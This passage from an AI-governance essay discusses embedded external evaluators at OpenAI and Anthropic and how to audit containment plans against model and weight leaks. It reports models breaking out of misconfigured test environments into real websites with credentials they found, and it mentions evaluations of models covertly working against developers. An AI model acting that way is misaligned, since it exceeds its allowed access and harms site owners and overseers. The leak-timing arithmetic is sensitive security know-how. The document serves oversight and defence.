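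| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | The first phase covers that one run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
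| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers and office space, and that employees may talk to them much as they would to a colleague. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand but cannot veto publication, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are progress, because none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had promised not to interfere with outside findings.

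Accenture's role is more questionable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an employee who fears dismissal is less likely to tell an auditor about an unreported leak.

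On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks from early December, and acknowledges that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It can ask for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

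Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). His conclusion seems fair, given Transluce's own description.

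For a leak plan, what the assessments cover matters as much as the access evaluators have. OpenAI's first round concentrates on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. That work is relevant to escapes, but none of the published descriptions mentions stolen logins, theft of weights or partners' logs. METR's broader remit at Anthropic could include them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. A developer could ask them to try to disprove its containment assumptions.

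### Could an auditor cause a leak?

Every outside evaluator is another organisation that could leak the model. OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured test environment had let one of its models break into a real website and operate the site with credentials the model found, much as Claude had done from Irregular's environments. Irregular investigated the OpenAI case too. A fault at one testing company can therefore affect several developers. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy who recruited one of its staff might learn about both.

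The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of when an audit is worth the extra risk. If an auditor is as likely to leak as each partner, the audit has to reduce the partners' combined risk by more than 1/n, where n is the number of partners. That is about 9% for 11 partners and 0.5% for 200. If the auditor is five times as likely to leak, the thresholds rise to about 45% and 2.5%. In a programme the size of Glasswing, an audit that found one shared contractor with excessive permissions could easily remove more risk than it added. In a very small programme, a careless auditor could add more risk than the audit removes.

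Working on site helps because evaluators use the developer's machines, so nothing sensitive has to cross their own networks. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest. The screening is sensible, but it gives OpenAI some influence over who assesses it. That influence would be harder to abuse if OpenAI had to give written reasons for each rejection and the evaluator could publish a summary of them.

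An auditor of a leak plan also needs less access than someone testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The auditor can measure how quickly access is revoked by using an account that reaches only a harmless model, provided the account goes through the same systems as accounts for the restricted model. The auditor can also compare logs with server counts without reading conversations, and doesn't need a copy of the weights. Developers could therefore appoint separate people to audit containment and to test capabilities, without giving either group the other's access.

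### Putting eight questions to a clause

Suppose a framework contains this invented clause:

> Model R poses a low risk because we limit it to trusted partners under strict security controls. We monitor its use and will take appropriate action, including suspending access, if we learn of a breach. We will inform the authorities where appropriate and review these measures regularly.

| Question | What the clause offers |
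|---|---|
| What does it assume about containment? | That only trusted partners can use the model; nothing about classifiers or weights |
| Which attackers does it exclude? | None named, so "strict" could mean anything |
| Is there a register of everyone with access? | Only partners appear, which leaves out vendors, testers and hosting staff |
| How soon would the company notice a leak? | No time given; "if we learn" allows for waiting until a reporter calls |
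| Who can cut off access? | "We" |
| What happens if someone takes the weights? | Suspending access, which would not affect the copy |
| Whom will the company notify, and when? | "The authorities where appropriate" |
| When did it last test the plan, and what happened? | No test; a review could mean rereading the document |

The clause partly answers the first question and fails the other seven. A version that answers them all might read:

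> Only people and systems in our access register may use Model R. The register covers customers, vendors, testers, auditors, hosting staff and government users. We rate the model's risk as low, assuming that nobody outside the register can use it, its classifiers run on every route that the register does not exempt, and nobody has copied its weights without permission. We designed our security to stop criminal groups and employees who cannot reach the weights. The rating does not cover theft by a state that targets us or by an employee who can reach the weights. An alert will reach the person on call within 15 minutes if an account uses Model R outside its register entry, and within 30 minutes if unexplained outgoing data passes a limit that our auditor has checked. That person may suspend any user, vendor or partner without approval, and must close every affected route within another 30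 minutes. If we have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has copied the weights, the low rating lapses. Within 24 hours the chief executive will start warning the makers of software with serious unpatched flaws that Model R has found. We will keep the hosted model running for defenders unless the thief is using it. We will notify the named agency within 72 hours of any suspected copying or unauthorised use, whether or not harm has followed. We last tested these limits on 12 October 2026. One cloud partner failed the test by taking 71 minutes to close a dummy account. It took 26 minutes in a second test on 2 November. We will test again by 31 January 2027 and publish the result.

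The new version still needs checking against the size of the model. Suppose the confidential data limit is 25 gigabytes and the smallest usable copy of Model R is 500 gigabytes. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief who trips the alarm at that limit can take another 450 gigabytes in the hour before the routes have to close, for a total of 475. The plan would stop the thief only about three minutes before the copy was complete, so the company should slow the connection or shorten its time limits.

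Company lawyers may object that the rewritten clause creates many more commitments that the company could break. Security staff may object that it tells thieves how long they have. The security concern is a good reason to keep the exact data limit private, as the clause does, and perhaps the response times too if an auditor can confirm them. It is a weaker reason to hide which attackers the plan excludes, since a state capable of stealing the weights probably has a fair idea already. A regulator reviewing the clause could start with the last paragraph and ask for the raw timings from October, because a company could write everything before that paragraph without running any drills.
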